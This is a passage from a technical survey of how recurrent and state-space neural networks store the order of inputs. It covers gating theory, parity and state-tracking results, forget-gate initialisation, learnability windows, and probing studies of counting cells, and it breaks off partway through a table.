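| Mamba, one stored number | e^(−aΔ) | (1 − e^(−aΔ))·u/a | u/a |

In the last row, u is the weighted input, a is a positive constant set by training, and Δ is a step size that depends on the current input. When Δ is 0, the stored value doesn't change, which is how the model should treat a distractor. When Δ is large, the new input replaces nearly all of the old value. None of the last three models can act as a pure adder, so all of them can use decay to distinguish which of two inputs came first.

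These updates are easy to run in parallel. A step with gate f₁ and write w₁, followed by a step with f₂ and w₂, has the same effect as a single step with gate f₁·f₂ and write f₂·w₁ + w₂. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and cover 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. Feedback from the hidden state prevents this because it makes the gates at each step depend on the result of the step before.

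xLSTM, which Beck and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines both approaches. Its mLSTM cells store a matrix and have gates that depend only on the input, so they can run in parallel. Its sLSTM cells keep the feedback from the hidden state and have to run step by step.

Stacking layers restores part of what the missing feedback provided, because a lower layer can take the place of feedback in the first-arrival circuit. Suppose every A or B moves a cell in layer 1 halfway towards 1, while distractors leave it unchanged. The cell reaches 0.5 at the first relevant symbol, 0.75 at the second, and higher values after that. In layer 2, A sets a cell to +1 and B sets it to −1, but only while the layer 1 cell is below 0.6. For BAB, the layer 1 cell takes the values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the layer 2 cell moves to −1 at the first step and stays there.

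A 2024 theorem by Sarrof and colleagues generalizes this point. According to *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025), it shows that stacked models with non-negative, input-dependent gates, such as Mamba, can solve every *star-free* task. Roughly, these are the tasks that a finite-state machine can solve without counting in cycles. Examples include "which came first?" and "was there an A somewhere before a B?"

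### From parity to long chains of swaps

The same theorem shows that these networks cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd), even though parity does not depend on order. During a long run of 1s, a cell with a fixed gate between 0 and 1 moves steadily towards its resting value and, at limited precision, eventually stops changing. The layer above then receives a constant input, so its cells settle too. Once every layer has settled, another 1 leaves the memory unchanged, although it changes the correct answer. A gate of exactly 1 does not help, because the cell then either ignores the 1s or keeps growing until it runs out of precision.

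*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and Zela, 2024) extended Mamba's gate range to include negative values, and the modified models solved parity. At each 1 in the input, a gate of −1 flips the sign of the stored number if nothing new is written. An ordinary LSTM's forget gate is never negative, so an LSTM has to flip its memory through hidden-state feedback.

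Parity is the simplest case of *state tracking*. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes such problems as a sequence of updates to a small world, followed by a question about the world's final state. Order matters in many of them. If x, y, z start as 0, 1, 2, swapping x with y and then y with z gives 1, 2, 0, while the same swaps in the opposite order give 2, 0, 1. Knowing which swap came first would settle this example, but a chain of a hundred swaps has far too many possible orders to handle one comparison at a time, so the network has to update the arrangement as it reads each swap.

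Shakerinava and colleagues proved that a single layer cannot do this if each stored number has its own multiplier and the multipliers and writes depend only on the current input. The result holds even with negative or complex multipliers, however powerful the decoder is. It concerns *groups*, which are collections of operations that can each be undone. At finite precision, one such layer can track a group over sequences of any length only if the order of the operations never matters.

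The proof first sorts the stored numbers by how the inputs change them. Suppose one swap shrinks a stored number towards a resting value. Repeating that swap a thousand times erases the information in that number but leaves x, y and z as they were. The network must still give the right answer afterwards, so it cannot depend on that number. Shakerinava and colleagues show that numbers that grow or drift are equally dispensable. Every input rotates each remaining number about some centre in the complex plane. If two inputs had different centres, some sequence of them would make the number grow without limit. The centres must therefore coincide, and rotations about a common centre give the same result in any order.

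The centre of rotation equals the resting value, w/(1 − f). A forgetting cell can record the order of A and B because their resting values differ. Over long chains, different resting values lead either to forgetting or to numbers that exceed any fixed range.

Extra layers help with some groups. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that k layers are enough exactly when the group can be broken into k stages and order does not matter within any stage. Tracking swaps of three variables takes two layers. The lower layer flips a sign at every swap, and the upper layer rotates by thirds of a turn in a direction that depends on that sign. Mamba cannot use this construction because its multipliers are never negative. Swaps of five variables cannot be broken into such stages, so no number of layers is enough.

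Merrill and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about five objects in a different way. They unrolled the memory into a sum in which each write is multiplied by all later gates,

c(T) = Σ_j w(j)·f(j+1)·…·f(T).

If the gates depend only on the input, a circuit can compute all the gates at once, then the products, then the sum, and its depth doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. A Mamba network with a fixed number of layers can therefore solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. The same is true of S4, an earlier state-space model whose multipliers never change. Tracking swaps of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and allows circuits to become deeper as inputs get longer. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, neither model can track these swaps.

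The two results rest on different assumptions. The theorem of Merrill and colleagues allows numerical precision to grow slowly with sequence length, and it covers S4 even when its multipliers form a full matrix. However, it depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. It also doesn't rule out tracking three objects, because groups that can be broken down in this way lie inside TC⁰, as *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) explains. Shakerinava and colleagues need no conjecture, but they assume fixed precision.

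The conjecture is widely believed but unproved. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which separates classes of circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. TC⁰ and NC¹ are traditional classes.

### What trained models manage

Merrill and colleagues trained models on three tasks with 60 possible operations each. One was addition modulo 60, where order does not matter, and the other two used groups in which order matters. A simple recurrent network with one layer passed 90% accuracy on all three, however long the sequences were. On both order-dependent tasks, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer. One of these two tasks lies inside TC⁰, so the complexity argument does not explain why the models needed more layers for it.

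Shakerinava and colleagues used a harder test. They trained on sequences of up to 60 steps, tested whether accuracy exceeded 90% on sequences of 100 to 1,000 steps, and reported the best of three random starts.

| Task | Mamba, 1 layer | Mamba with negative gates, 1 layer | Simple recurrent network, 1 layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | fails | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Addition modulo 60 | fails | fails | fails |
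| Rearranging three items | fails | fails | 1,000 steps |
| Even rearrangements of five items | fails | fails | fails |

A one-layer recurrent network with feedback can represent any of these tasks, so limits on what it can represent do not explain the recurrent network's failures in the last column. Merrill and colleagues trained such networks to add modulo 60 and to compose even permutations of five items. But they trained and tested on sequences of the same length, so the networks did not have to generalize to longer ones.

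The stacked models, too, can fail to learn what they can represent. A two-layer model with complex multipliers can represent the rearrangement of three items, but ordinary training did not find a solution that worked on long sequences. When Shakerinava and colleagues started the weights close to a solution worked out by hand, the model learned the task and handled sequences at least four times as long as those in training. Neither group tested an LSTM. The theorems do not apply to an LSTM with its usual feedback, because its gates depend on the hidden state.

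### Moving values between cells

A model can track swaps without hidden-state feedback if an input can move values from one cell to another. If five cells hold the labels of five objects, the network swaps the first and third objects by exchanging the values in their cells. The models above can only rescale each value in place, but a matrix that depends on the input can perform the exchange. For two cells, that matrix replaces (p, q) with (q, p), which leaves the sum p + q unchanged and multiplies the difference p − q by −1.

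This explains why negative multipliers matter here too. DeltaNet, a recurrent model whose inputs can mix its stored values, originally restricted these multipliers (the eigenvalues of its matrix) to between 0 and 1, which rules out an exact swap. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range down to −1. They proved that products of such matrices are enough for any task that a finite-state machine can solve, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model without loss of stability. Merrill and colleagues found that a version of S4 with input-dependent matrices learned all three of their tasks with one layer. Matrices can be merged in pairs, as single gates can, so these models still run in parallel.

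*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and PD-SSM among the recent models with this ability, but describes such models as still weak at recalling many separate items because their memory has a fixed size. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which nonlinear networks can express more than linear ones but are harder to run in parallel. *M²RNN* (2026) returns to nonlinear updates to track state.

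*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) uses program code as a more realistic test. DeltaNet with the extended range learned to follow variables through Python sessions even when the training text rarely showed their values, while transformers failed even when it showed them often. The paper also identifies a limit of linear updates. If a swap happens only with some probability, or the network sees only part of what happened, the network has to keep a probability for each possible arrangement and rescale those probabilities as evidence comes in. A linear update cannot do this rescaling exactly, because it requires dividing by a total that depends on the current memory.

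## 2012 to 2026: when training finds a solution that stores order

A few LSTM cells with well-chosen weights can store the order of A and B for hundreds of steps, but training starts from random weights and can end in a solution that ignores order. With enough help, though, gradient descent can find a solution that stores order even in a network without gates.

### A network without gates

In 2012, Pascanu and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network with 50 units on a version of the 1997 temporal order task. The relevant symbols are A and B. In a sequence of T steps, one appears between steps T/10 and 2T/10 and another between 4T/10 and 5T/10. A training run counted as a success if the network made errors on at most 1% of 10,000 test sequences.

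Ordinary gradient descent failed on sequences longer than 20 steps. The first remedy was gradient clipping: whenever the gradient's length exceeded 6, the training program scaled it back to 6, so that one exploding gradient could not throw the weights far off course. This raised the success rate on short sequences but did nothing beyond 20 steps, where the gradient was too small. The second remedy was a penalty, added to the loss with a weight of 2:

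Ω = Σ_k ( ‖δ(k)‖ / ‖δ(k+1)‖ − 1 )²

Here δ(k+1) is the error signal at step k+1, and δ(k) is that signal after it has passed back one more step. The penalty is zero when the signal stays the same size at every step.

Pascanu and colleagues give a reason why the ordinary loss is not enough. The network cannot learn which distant inputs to ignore until error signals reach them, which requires it to first become more sensitive to distant inputs in general. At first, this makes its answers worse because it also becomes more sensitive to distractors. Minimizing the loss alone therefore moves the network away from the solution at this stage. The penalty pushes it through, but clipping is still necessary because an error signal that no longer shrinks is more likely to explode.

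With both remedies, every run succeeded on sequences of up to 200 steps. A single network trained on lengths from 50 to 200 also worked on sequences of 400 steps. In the 1997 experiment, a network could have distinguished early symbols from late ones by counting steps. Training on mixed lengths rules this out. In a 50-step sequence the second symbol arrives between steps 20 and 25, but in a 200-step sequence the first symbol arrives between steps 20 and 40. A symbol at step 22 could be the first or the second, so the network has to use what it has already stored.

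The LSTMs of 1997 had solved tasks with sequences of 100 to 110 steps without any such penalty. Gates make it much easier for training to find a solution that stores order, but a network can store order without them.

### Where the forget gate starts

In an LSTM, a forget gate near 1 has much the same effect as the penalty. But if the gate starts too low, little of the training signal from a distant symbol remains to correct the gate.

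Early in training the weights are small, so the forget gate f stays close to σ(b_f), where b_f is its bias. A bias of 0 gives a gate of 0.5, and the cell loses half its value at every step. The forgetting time, T = 1/(1 − f), is the number of steps after which a slowly fading cell still holds about 37% of its value. The bias that gives a forgetting time of T is b_f = log(T − 1).

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, arrived at this rule by asking what happens to a network when somebody stretches its input. Suppose that nine blanks follow every symbol. To behave as before, the network must change its memory at a tenth of the speed:

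h(t) = z·h̃(t) + (1 − z)·h(t−1), with z = 0.1.

If the number of blanks varies, z must vary too, and the network must compute it from the input. z is then a gate of the same form as the GRU's update gate, and 1/z is the forgetting time. Distractors in an order task are like these blanks, except that the network has to learn to treat them as blank.

To test the argument, Tallec and Ollivier trained networks of 64 units to recall the previous character in a sequence stretched by repeating its characters or padding them with blanks. Plain recurrent networks got worse as the stretching increased. Networks with one constant z per unit performed well on uniform stretching but not on stretching that varied from character to character. Gated networks solved both versions perfectly.

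For an LSTM, the same reasoning leads to what Tallec and Ollivier call chrono initialization:

b_f = log(u), with u drawn uniformly between 1 and T_max − 1, and b_i = −b_f.

T_max is the longest lag the network should handle, and b_i is the bias of the input gate. Each cell draws its own u, so the forgetting times start spread evenly between 2 and T_max. The second half of the rule sets the input gate to 1/T. A symbol's resting value, w/(1 − f), is then its candidate value, which lies between −1 and 1. With an input gate of 0.5 and a forgetting time of 1,000 steps, a constant candidate would drive the cell towards 500 times the candidate's value.

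The following example shows how different biases affect the storage of order. A has a candidate value of 1 and B has a candidate value of −1. They arrive 10 steps apart, followed by 100 distractors that write nothing. The gates stay at their starting values, with b_i = −b_f.

| Forget bias | Forget gate | Forgetting time | Share of a value left after 100 steps | Final difference between the two orders |
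|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1 | 0.731 | 3.7 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 0.881 | 8.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.0007 |
| 6.91 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.00002 |

Biases of 1 and 2 are the usual choices. Tallec and Ollivier explain why they work for medium lags and fail for long ones. The table is consistent with this, since almost nothing is left for training to use after 100 steps. But a very slow gate is not ideal either, because a cell that barely forgets ends at nearly the same value for both orders. In this example, the difference is largest at a forgetting time of around 50 steps. Chrono initialization gives cells a range of forgetting times, so guessing the right one matters less.

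Tallec and Ollivier compared chrono initialization with a forget bias of 1 in LSTMs with 128 cells. In the copy task, the network reads ten characters, waits for T steps and then reproduces them. Chrono initialization did far better at both T = 500 and T = 2,000. When the wait varied from sequence to sequence, the two schemes performed equally well for waits of up to 500 steps, but chrono initialization did much better for waits of up to 1,000. In the adding task, where the network sums two marked numbers, chrono initialization made learning seven times faster on sequences of 750 steps. Only the copy task requires the network to store order, since a sum is the same whichever number comes first. The ten characters to be copied arrive back to back, with no distractors between them. The experiments did not include the temporal order task. On ordinary text, where nearby characters matter most,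 the gain was tiny (1.37 against 1.38 bits per character).

Training can change these starting values. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) applied the scheme to an LSTM variant that keeps only the forget gate, where the slowest cells work somewhat like direct connections between distant steps. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the scheme as popular. It finds that with an output-gate bias of 0, the critical gain, a measure of how large the random recurrent weights can be before the network stops settling back to zero, is 2 for any T_max. An engineer can therefore choose the time range without rescaling those weights.

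### How much data a long lag needs

A gradient that reaches back 500 steps may still be useless if it is smaller than the random variation between training sequences. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2026; first released in 2025, revised in August 2026) calculates how many sequences are needed to distinguish the gradient from this variation.

The calculation starts from the envelope f(ℓ), a function of the lag ℓ that is distinct from the forget gate f(t). For each cell, Livi multiplies the learning rate by the factors that the gradient accumulates as it is propagated back ℓ steps. The envelope is the sum of the absolute values of these products over all cells. In an LSTM, the main factor is the product of the forget gates over those steps, and the other gates and the recurrent weights add corrections. The average signal from lag ℓ is proportional to f(ℓ).

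Around that average there is noise, because sequences differ. Livi models it with a family of distributions that has a tail index α between 1 and 2. At α = 2 the noise follows the normal distribution. At lower values, extreme gradients are more common and the variance is infinite. Averaging over N sequences shrinks the noise in proportion to N^(−1/κ), where

κ = α/(α − 1).

For normal noise κ is 2, so halving the noise takes four times as much data. For α = 1.5, κ is 3 and halving the noise takes eight times as much.

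A lag counts as detectable when its signal exceeds the noise by a fixed factor, which means that f(ℓ)·N^(1/κ) must exceed some constant. Solving for N gives the data requirement, up to a constant factor:

N(ℓ) ≈ f(ℓ)^(−κ).

The learnability window is the largest lag that passes this test with the data available. How it grows depends on how the envelope decays. The last column of the table assumes κ = 2, λ = 0.95 and β = ϑ = 1.

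| Envelope | Data needed for lag ℓ | Growth of the window H | A 100-step window after doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: λ^ℓ | λ^(−κℓ) | H grows as log N | 107 steps |
| Power law: ℓ^(−β) | ℓ^(κβ) | H grows as N^(1/(κβ)) | 141 steps |
| Logarithmic: 1/(log(1+ℓ))^ϑ | (log(1+ℓ))^(κϑ) | log(1+H) grows as N^(1/(κϑ)) | about 680 steps |

The first row comes from a simplified case in which the forget gate alone sets the envelope and equals 0.95 in every cell at every step. Then f(ℓ) = 0.95^ℓ, and doubling the data adds log 2/(2·log(1/0.95)) = 6.8 steps, or about 7, however long the window already is. Adding 100 steps takes about 28,500 times as much data, but only 7.5 times as much with a gate of 0.99, so for long lags a slower gate helps far more than a larger dataset.

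The simplification is a reasonable first guess. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) cites two later analyses in which the forget gate is central to setting an LSTM's time scale under more general conditions. But the cells in a real layer have different gates, and at long lags the slowest few supply nearly all of the signal. The envelope of a mixture of fast and slow cells can therefore decay much more slowly than that of a typical cell.

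Livi measured envelopes in five kinds of network with 256 units each. The target at each step was a weighted sum of the inputs 64, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 steps earlier, plus noise. Livi trained each network from five random starts on 8,000 sequences of 1,536 steps, then froze the weights and took measurements on 12,000 new sequences, at lags of up to 768 steps.

| Network | How the envelope decayed | Window at N = 25,600 |
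|---|---|---|
| One constant gate | exponentially, about 5% per step | 316 |
| One learned gate shared by all units | exponentially, about 7% per step | 162 |
| One learned gate per unit | roughly as ℓ^(−1.5) | 687 |
| GRU | roughly as ℓ^(−0.95) | 763 |
| LSTM | between the two types, about 0.4% per step | 768 |

The LSTM reached the largest lag by using a small number of very slow cells to carry the long-range signal, while most of its cells had a time scale of only about 2 steps. All its forget gates had started near 0.5, so training can produce slow cells from a poor start. The GRU had started out keeping about 95% of its memory at each step, and this difference makes the two designs hard to compare.

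The experiment supports the ranking of the networks better than it supports the growth laws. Livi calculated the windows for different values of N by inserting N into the detection formula, not by training networks on different amounts of data, and the largest N is more than twice the number of sequences measured. The network with one constant gate also departs from the simple law. Its envelope shrank by about 5% per step, as in the worked case, and its window was close to zero until N reached about 800. The five doublings from there to 25,600 sequences should have added about 35 steps, but the window reached 316. A likely reason is that the noise shrinks too. The derivation assumes that the noise stays within fixed bounds at all lags, but in the LSTM it fell about sixtyfold between lags 4 and 768.

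Livi also states that detecting a signal is necessary for learning but not sufficient. The study does not claim that any of the networks fitted its task well, and the task did not require them to identify which of two inputs came first.

### Tests on "A somewhere before B"

Formal languages allow a more direct test. In a *strictly piecewise* language, a string is valid if it contains none of a list of forbidden subsequences. *Multi-Element Long Distance Dependencies* (Mahalunkar and Kelleher, 2019) gives an example in which the only forbidden subsequence is ab, so bbcbdd is valid and bbabbbcbdd is not. To classify these strings correctly, a network must detect whether an a occurred anywhere before a b. If the forbidden subsequence has eight symbols, the network must track how many of the eight have already appeared in the right order.

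In *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning*, Avcu, Shibata and Heinz (2017) trained LSTMs and plain recurrent networks on six languages over the symbols a, b, c and d. Three of the languages each forbade one subsequence, which was two, four or eight symbols long. The other three forbade substrings of the same lengths, which a network can detect by looking at a few neighbouring symbols. Training sets had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 strings of up to 25 symbols, half of them valid.

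The LSTMs generally did worse on subsequences than on substrings. On the eight-symbol subsequence, the plain networks beat them, although the LSTM's design is supposed to help with such distant dependencies. RPNI, an older algorithm that infers a finite-state machine from examples, showed that the training data were sufficient in almost all of the subsequence experiments. LSTMs can also represent these languages, so they fell short because training did not find a good enough solution.

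Mahalunkar and Kelleher report from their earlier work that LSTM accuracy fell as strings got longer, even when the forbidden subsequences had only two symbols. In their 2019 experiments, they trained networks to predict the next symbol in strings from languages that forbid certain subsequences. An LSTM without attention did better than Transformer-XL, which combines attention with recurrence, for every length of forbidden subsequence they tried (1.41 against 1.69 bits per symbol for two symbols, and 1.71 against 2.08 for sixteen).

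*MLRegTest*, on which Shibata and Heinz also worked, extended the approach to 1,800 languages in 16 classes. These include 90 languages that forbid subsequences, 90 that require at least one from a list, and 90 that combine such conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The subsequences have up to six symbols, and the alphabets have 4, 16 or 64. Training strings were 20 to 29 symbols long. Each language had four test sets, one for each combination of length (20 to 29 symbols or 31 to 50) and type (random strings or near misses). The near misses were pairs of one valid and one invalid string that differed by a single inserted, deleted or replaced symbol.

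These are the mean accuracies over all 16 classes. The first three rows average over the four test sets, and the last four average over the three training set sizes.

| | LSTM | GRU | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training strings | 72.0% | 84.3% | 73.6% |
| 10,000 training strings | 85.5% | 93.4% | 79.6% |
| 100,000 training strings | 90.1% | 93.9% | 83.9% |
| Short random strings | 94.7% | 97.6% | 94.8% |
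| Long random strings | 91.1% | 96.6% | 85.0% |
| Short near misses | 74.8% | 84.5% | 71.4% |
| Long near misses | 71.3% | 84.6% | 66.2% |

The LSTM scored about three and a half points lower on longer strings and about twenty points lower on near misses. Random strings are an easier test because a random string of 25 symbols from a four-letter alphabet contains, on average, almost 19 pairs in which an a comes before a b. A network can miss most of these pairs and still reject the string, whereas a near miss may contain only one.

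Averaged over all network types, including transformers, accuracy was about 82% on languages that forbid a subsequence and 86% on those that forbid a substring. The difference between order over a distance and order between neighbours was real but small: it was statistically detectable only when the results for all the networks were pooled. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion states this result the wrong way round.)

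The GRU's large lead over the LSTM may be due more to training settings than to the LSTM's gates. On one task that depends on parity, the GRU reached 99.96% accuracy after training on 1,000 strings, while the LSTM stayed at chance. Each design had one fixed group of settings, with a learning rate of 0.01 for the GRU and 0.0001 for the LSTM. With 1,000 strings in batches of 64, training lasted about 1,000 steps. The LSTM's training method changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so most of its weights could move by only about 0.1 in total.

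### Conditions for learning order

The effect of lag depends mainly on the time range that the gates cover. A forget bias of 1 is adequate for strings of 25 symbols but a serious handicap at 500 steps, though Livi's LSTM shows that training can still succeed. Success at the lags used in training carries over only partly to longer ones. When Tallec and Ollivier trained networks on characters stretched by factors of up to 50 and tested them at up to ten times that, accuracy fell from 100% to around 75%.

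More training data helps, but by less each time. In *MLRegTest*, the LSTM gained 13.5 points from the first tenfold increase and 4.6 from the second. The choice of examples may matter as much as their number. All the training strings in the benchmark were random, so we don't know whether the networks would have learned a more exact rule from near misses.

Distractors can make even a very small memory hard to learn. In another experiment, Pascanu and colleagues trained a network to carry a single bit from the first step of a sequence to the last. Only one run in eight succeeded, even with the same remedies that had worked every time on the temporal order task. This task had 98 kinds of distractor instead of four. The network also had to predict each distractor, which was impossible, so most of the error it received had nothing to do with the bit.

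*MLRegTest* seems to show the opposite, since the LSTM did better with larger alphabets, but the task may hardly require order when the alphabet is large. One example is a language that forbids a before b, tested on random strings of 25 symbols, half of them valid. A network that rejects every string containing both symbols, in any order, is right about 61% of the time with four symbols in the alphabet and nearly 98% of the time with 64, because most valid strings in the larger alphabet lack one of the two. The near misses do not fully solve this problem, because a single edit often removes the only a or the only b. A strict test would swap the two symbols, which takes two edits.

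High accuracy is therefore evidence of stored order only if ignoring order would lower that accuracy. The benefit of storing order must also be detectable early in training. The 1997 task rewards a network for storing just one of the two symbols, but the delayed XOR problem does not, so at the start the average gradient for storing either input would be close to zero. Under Livi's formula, when the average signal is zero at every lag, no amount of data makes it detectable. In many practical tasks, order decides only a small share of the answers, which may be one reason why some trained language models do not keep the order of their words.

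## 2015 to 2022: order and position found inside trained networks

From 2015 onwards, researchers examined the memories of trained LSTMs to learn what their cells hold, which a network's accuracy does not show. They found cells that count and cells that track position, and in some networks they could recover the order of words from the final memory. Position matters for order because a network that counts the steps can treat an early A differently from a late one.

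### How a cell keeps count

Suppose that the forget gate f and the input gate i are both 1 and the candidate value never changes. The cell then grows by the same amount w at every step, and after t steps it holds w·t. If f is slightly below 1, the cell instead holds

c(t) = w·(1 − f^t)/(1 − f),

which levels off at the resting value w/(1 − f). With w = 1, the count looks like this:

| Steps | f = 1 | f = 0.999 | f = 0.99 |
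|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.96 | 9.56 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.2 | 63.4 |
| 300 | 300 | 259 | 95.1 |
| Growth at the next step | 1 | 0.74 | 0.05 |

Tanh flattens at large values, which sets a second limit. With w = 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds both tanh(10) and tanh(11) to exactly 1. A smaller write keeps the count in the steep part of tanh for longer, but it makes the values at neighbouring steps closer together. If the cell adds 0.01 per step, tanh(c) rises by 0.0042 between steps 100 and 101, but by only 0.0001 between steps 300 and 301.

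*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) reports an extreme case in a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly and has an added LSTM-style memory. In versions without a forget gate, the average size of a cell value was 7 to 8 after 12 repeats and 31 to 40 after 60. At that size tanh(c) is practically 1 or −1, so the rest of the network received only a fixed pattern of signs. With a forget gate, the average stayed between 0.6 and 2.4.

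Although tanh flattens the differences between large counts, a cell that counts up and then down can still show whether it has returned to exactly zero, however high it went in between, because tanh(0) is 0 and tanh(1) is 0.76.

### Peepholes

In 2000, Gers and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent Nets that Time and Count* introduced peephole connections. With a peephole, the input gate also depends directly on the cell value:

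i(t) = σ(W_i·x(t) + U_i·h(t−1) + p_i·c(t−1) + b_i),

where p_i is the weight of the peephole, and the other gates get a similar term.

Suppose a gate should open when a cell that adds 1 per step reaches 50. With a peephole weight of 20 and an offset of −990, the sum inside σ is −10 when the cell holds 49 and +10 when it holds 50, so the gate goes from shut to open in one step. The hidden state could not control the gate this way, because tanh(49) and tanh(50) are both almost exactly 1. If the cell added 0.02 per step instead, the hidden values at steps 49 and 50 would differ by 0.0085, and the gate would need a weight of about 2,350 to respond as sharply. A peephole also works while the output gate is shut and the hidden state is zero.

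Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, found that an LSTM with peepholes can learn to distinguish between spikes spaced 49 steps apart and spikes spaced 50 steps apart, without any shorter training examples. Five years earlier, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had doubted that gradient training could separate 99 steps from 100. Peepholes remain optional, and the software library TensorFlow offers them as a separate, experimental type of cell.

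### LSTMs count and GRUs do not

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared the LSTM with a counter machine, which has a finite set of states plus a few counters that it can raise, lower or compare with zero. An LSTM cell can do all of this. It counts up or down when f = i = 1 and the candidate is +1 or −1, holds its value when f = 1 and i = 0, and resets when both gates are 0.

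A GRU can't count without limit because its memory stays between −1 and 1. Each update combines the old value with a candidate in that range, using weights that sum to one. A GRU could mark each symbol by halving a stored value, but precision limits how often it can do so, and it has no matching operation to double the value again. Weiss and colleagues point out that an LSTM can no longer count without limit in a single cell if its designer ties the gates so that i = 1 − f.

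They then trained both kinds of network, each with ten cells or units, to recognize two languages. Strings in aⁿbⁿ have a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, and strings in aⁿbⁿcⁿ end with an additional run of c's of the same length.

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ, trained up to n = 100 | correct up to n = 256 | wrongly accepts one extra b when n > 38 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ, trained up to n = 50 | correct up to n = 100 | already accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² |
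| Accuracy on 1,000 test strings, aⁿbⁿ | 100% | 87.0% |
| Accuracy on 1,000 test strings, aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 98.6% | 86.9% |

Recordings of the LSTM's memory showed individual cells rising during the a's and falling during the b's. The GRU's memory showed no clear counters.

These results establish counting but provide little evidence about order. A cell that adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b ends at zero for aabb, abab and bbaa. The counter machine for aⁿbⁿ uses its finite set of states to check order separately. If an a arrives after a b, the machine enters a rejecting state and never leaves it. But in the experiments, every a came before every b even in the invalid strings, which differed from the valid ones only in the lengths of their runs. A network could therefore score 100% without checking order.

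### Why trained counters drift

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, tested whether networks that learn to count on short sequences can still count on much longer ones. They trained ten LSTMs, each with a single cell, to recognize when a sequence of brackets is complete, using sequences of up to 50 brackets. Every LSTM was almost perfect on sequences of up to 100 brackets, but none classified any of 100 sequences of 1,000 brackets correctly throughout. On these longer sequences, the LSTMs made their first error after about 917 brackets on average, compared with 473 for GRUs.

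A small leak in the forget gate is enough to cause this. If a cell adds 1 for each of n opening brackets and subtracts 1 for each of n closing brackets, it should end at zero, but with a forget gate of f it ends at

−(1 − f^n)²/(1 − f).

For f = 0.999, the error is −0.10 when n = 10 and −9.1 when n = 100. If the output layer treats anything between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero, the network is right for every n up to 22 and wrong from 23 on. Raising f to 0.9999 delays the first wrong answer only to n = 71, because the error grows roughly with the square of n. A network can therefore be right throughout its training range without having learned an exact counter.

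When El-Naggar and colleagues tested LSTMs on sequences of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most failed slightly before the end, as they would if the count gradually decayed and reached zero too soon. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM made the opposite error on strings of n a's followed by n b's. When n exceeded 256, it required one b too many, so its count must have fallen less over the b's than it rose over the a's.

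The failure comes from training rather than from the LSTM's design. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) compares a hand-built LSTM with the best one found by training. The hand-built LSTM gives the correct probabilities for aⁿbⁿ at every n, while the trained one first fails at n = 73.

### Recalling the middle word

Counting becomes useful for position when another part of the network can act on the count. *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data* (Liu, Levy and colleagues, 2018) found such a case in an LSTM that had to read a sequence of words and then name the middle one. The researchers chose the middle word because the last would be too easy. A network can keep the last word by setting its forget gate to 0 and its input gate to 1.

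Each experiment used sequences of a single length, between 10 and 300 words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Liu and colleagues froze the random input and output word vectors, so training changed only the LSTM's own weights. They built the test sequences by drawing words at random from the 100 rarest, so a network could not do well by guessing common words or relying on grammar.

A network can recall the middle word of a sequence by counting up to it, storing it, and then keeping the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the end. To look for a counter, Liu and colleagues took a 100-unit network that perfectly recalled the middle word of 300-word sequences. They fitted a linear regression to predict the number of words read so far from the cell state, and it explained 99.8% of the variation (R² = 0.998). The best single units, 77 and 61, reached R² values of 0.919 and 0.901.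 On a sample sequence, both rose in a nearly straight line until the target word and then fell almost to zero.

The two findings about single units are not quite consistent. A unit that rises steadily to the middle and then stays at zero would have an R² of only about 0.2 over a whole sequence, so the regressions for single units presumably covered only the steps up to the target. Over 300 steps, even an R² of 0.998 leaves a typical error of about four steps. The network must find one exact word, so it must use something more precise than this regression, such as a gate that responds steeply when the count reaches a certain value.

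The shape of the two curves makes the counting solution plausible, since a counter is no longer useful once the word is in memory. But Liu and colleagues did not change the value of unit 77 to see whether the network then stored an earlier or later word. Because the length never varied within an experiment, the network could have solved the task just by learning to store the 151st word, which is the middle of 300 words but not of 200.

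The training data made a large difference. The table gives the longest sequences that an LSTM with 50 units could handle.

| Training sequences | Longest length with successful recall |
|---|---|
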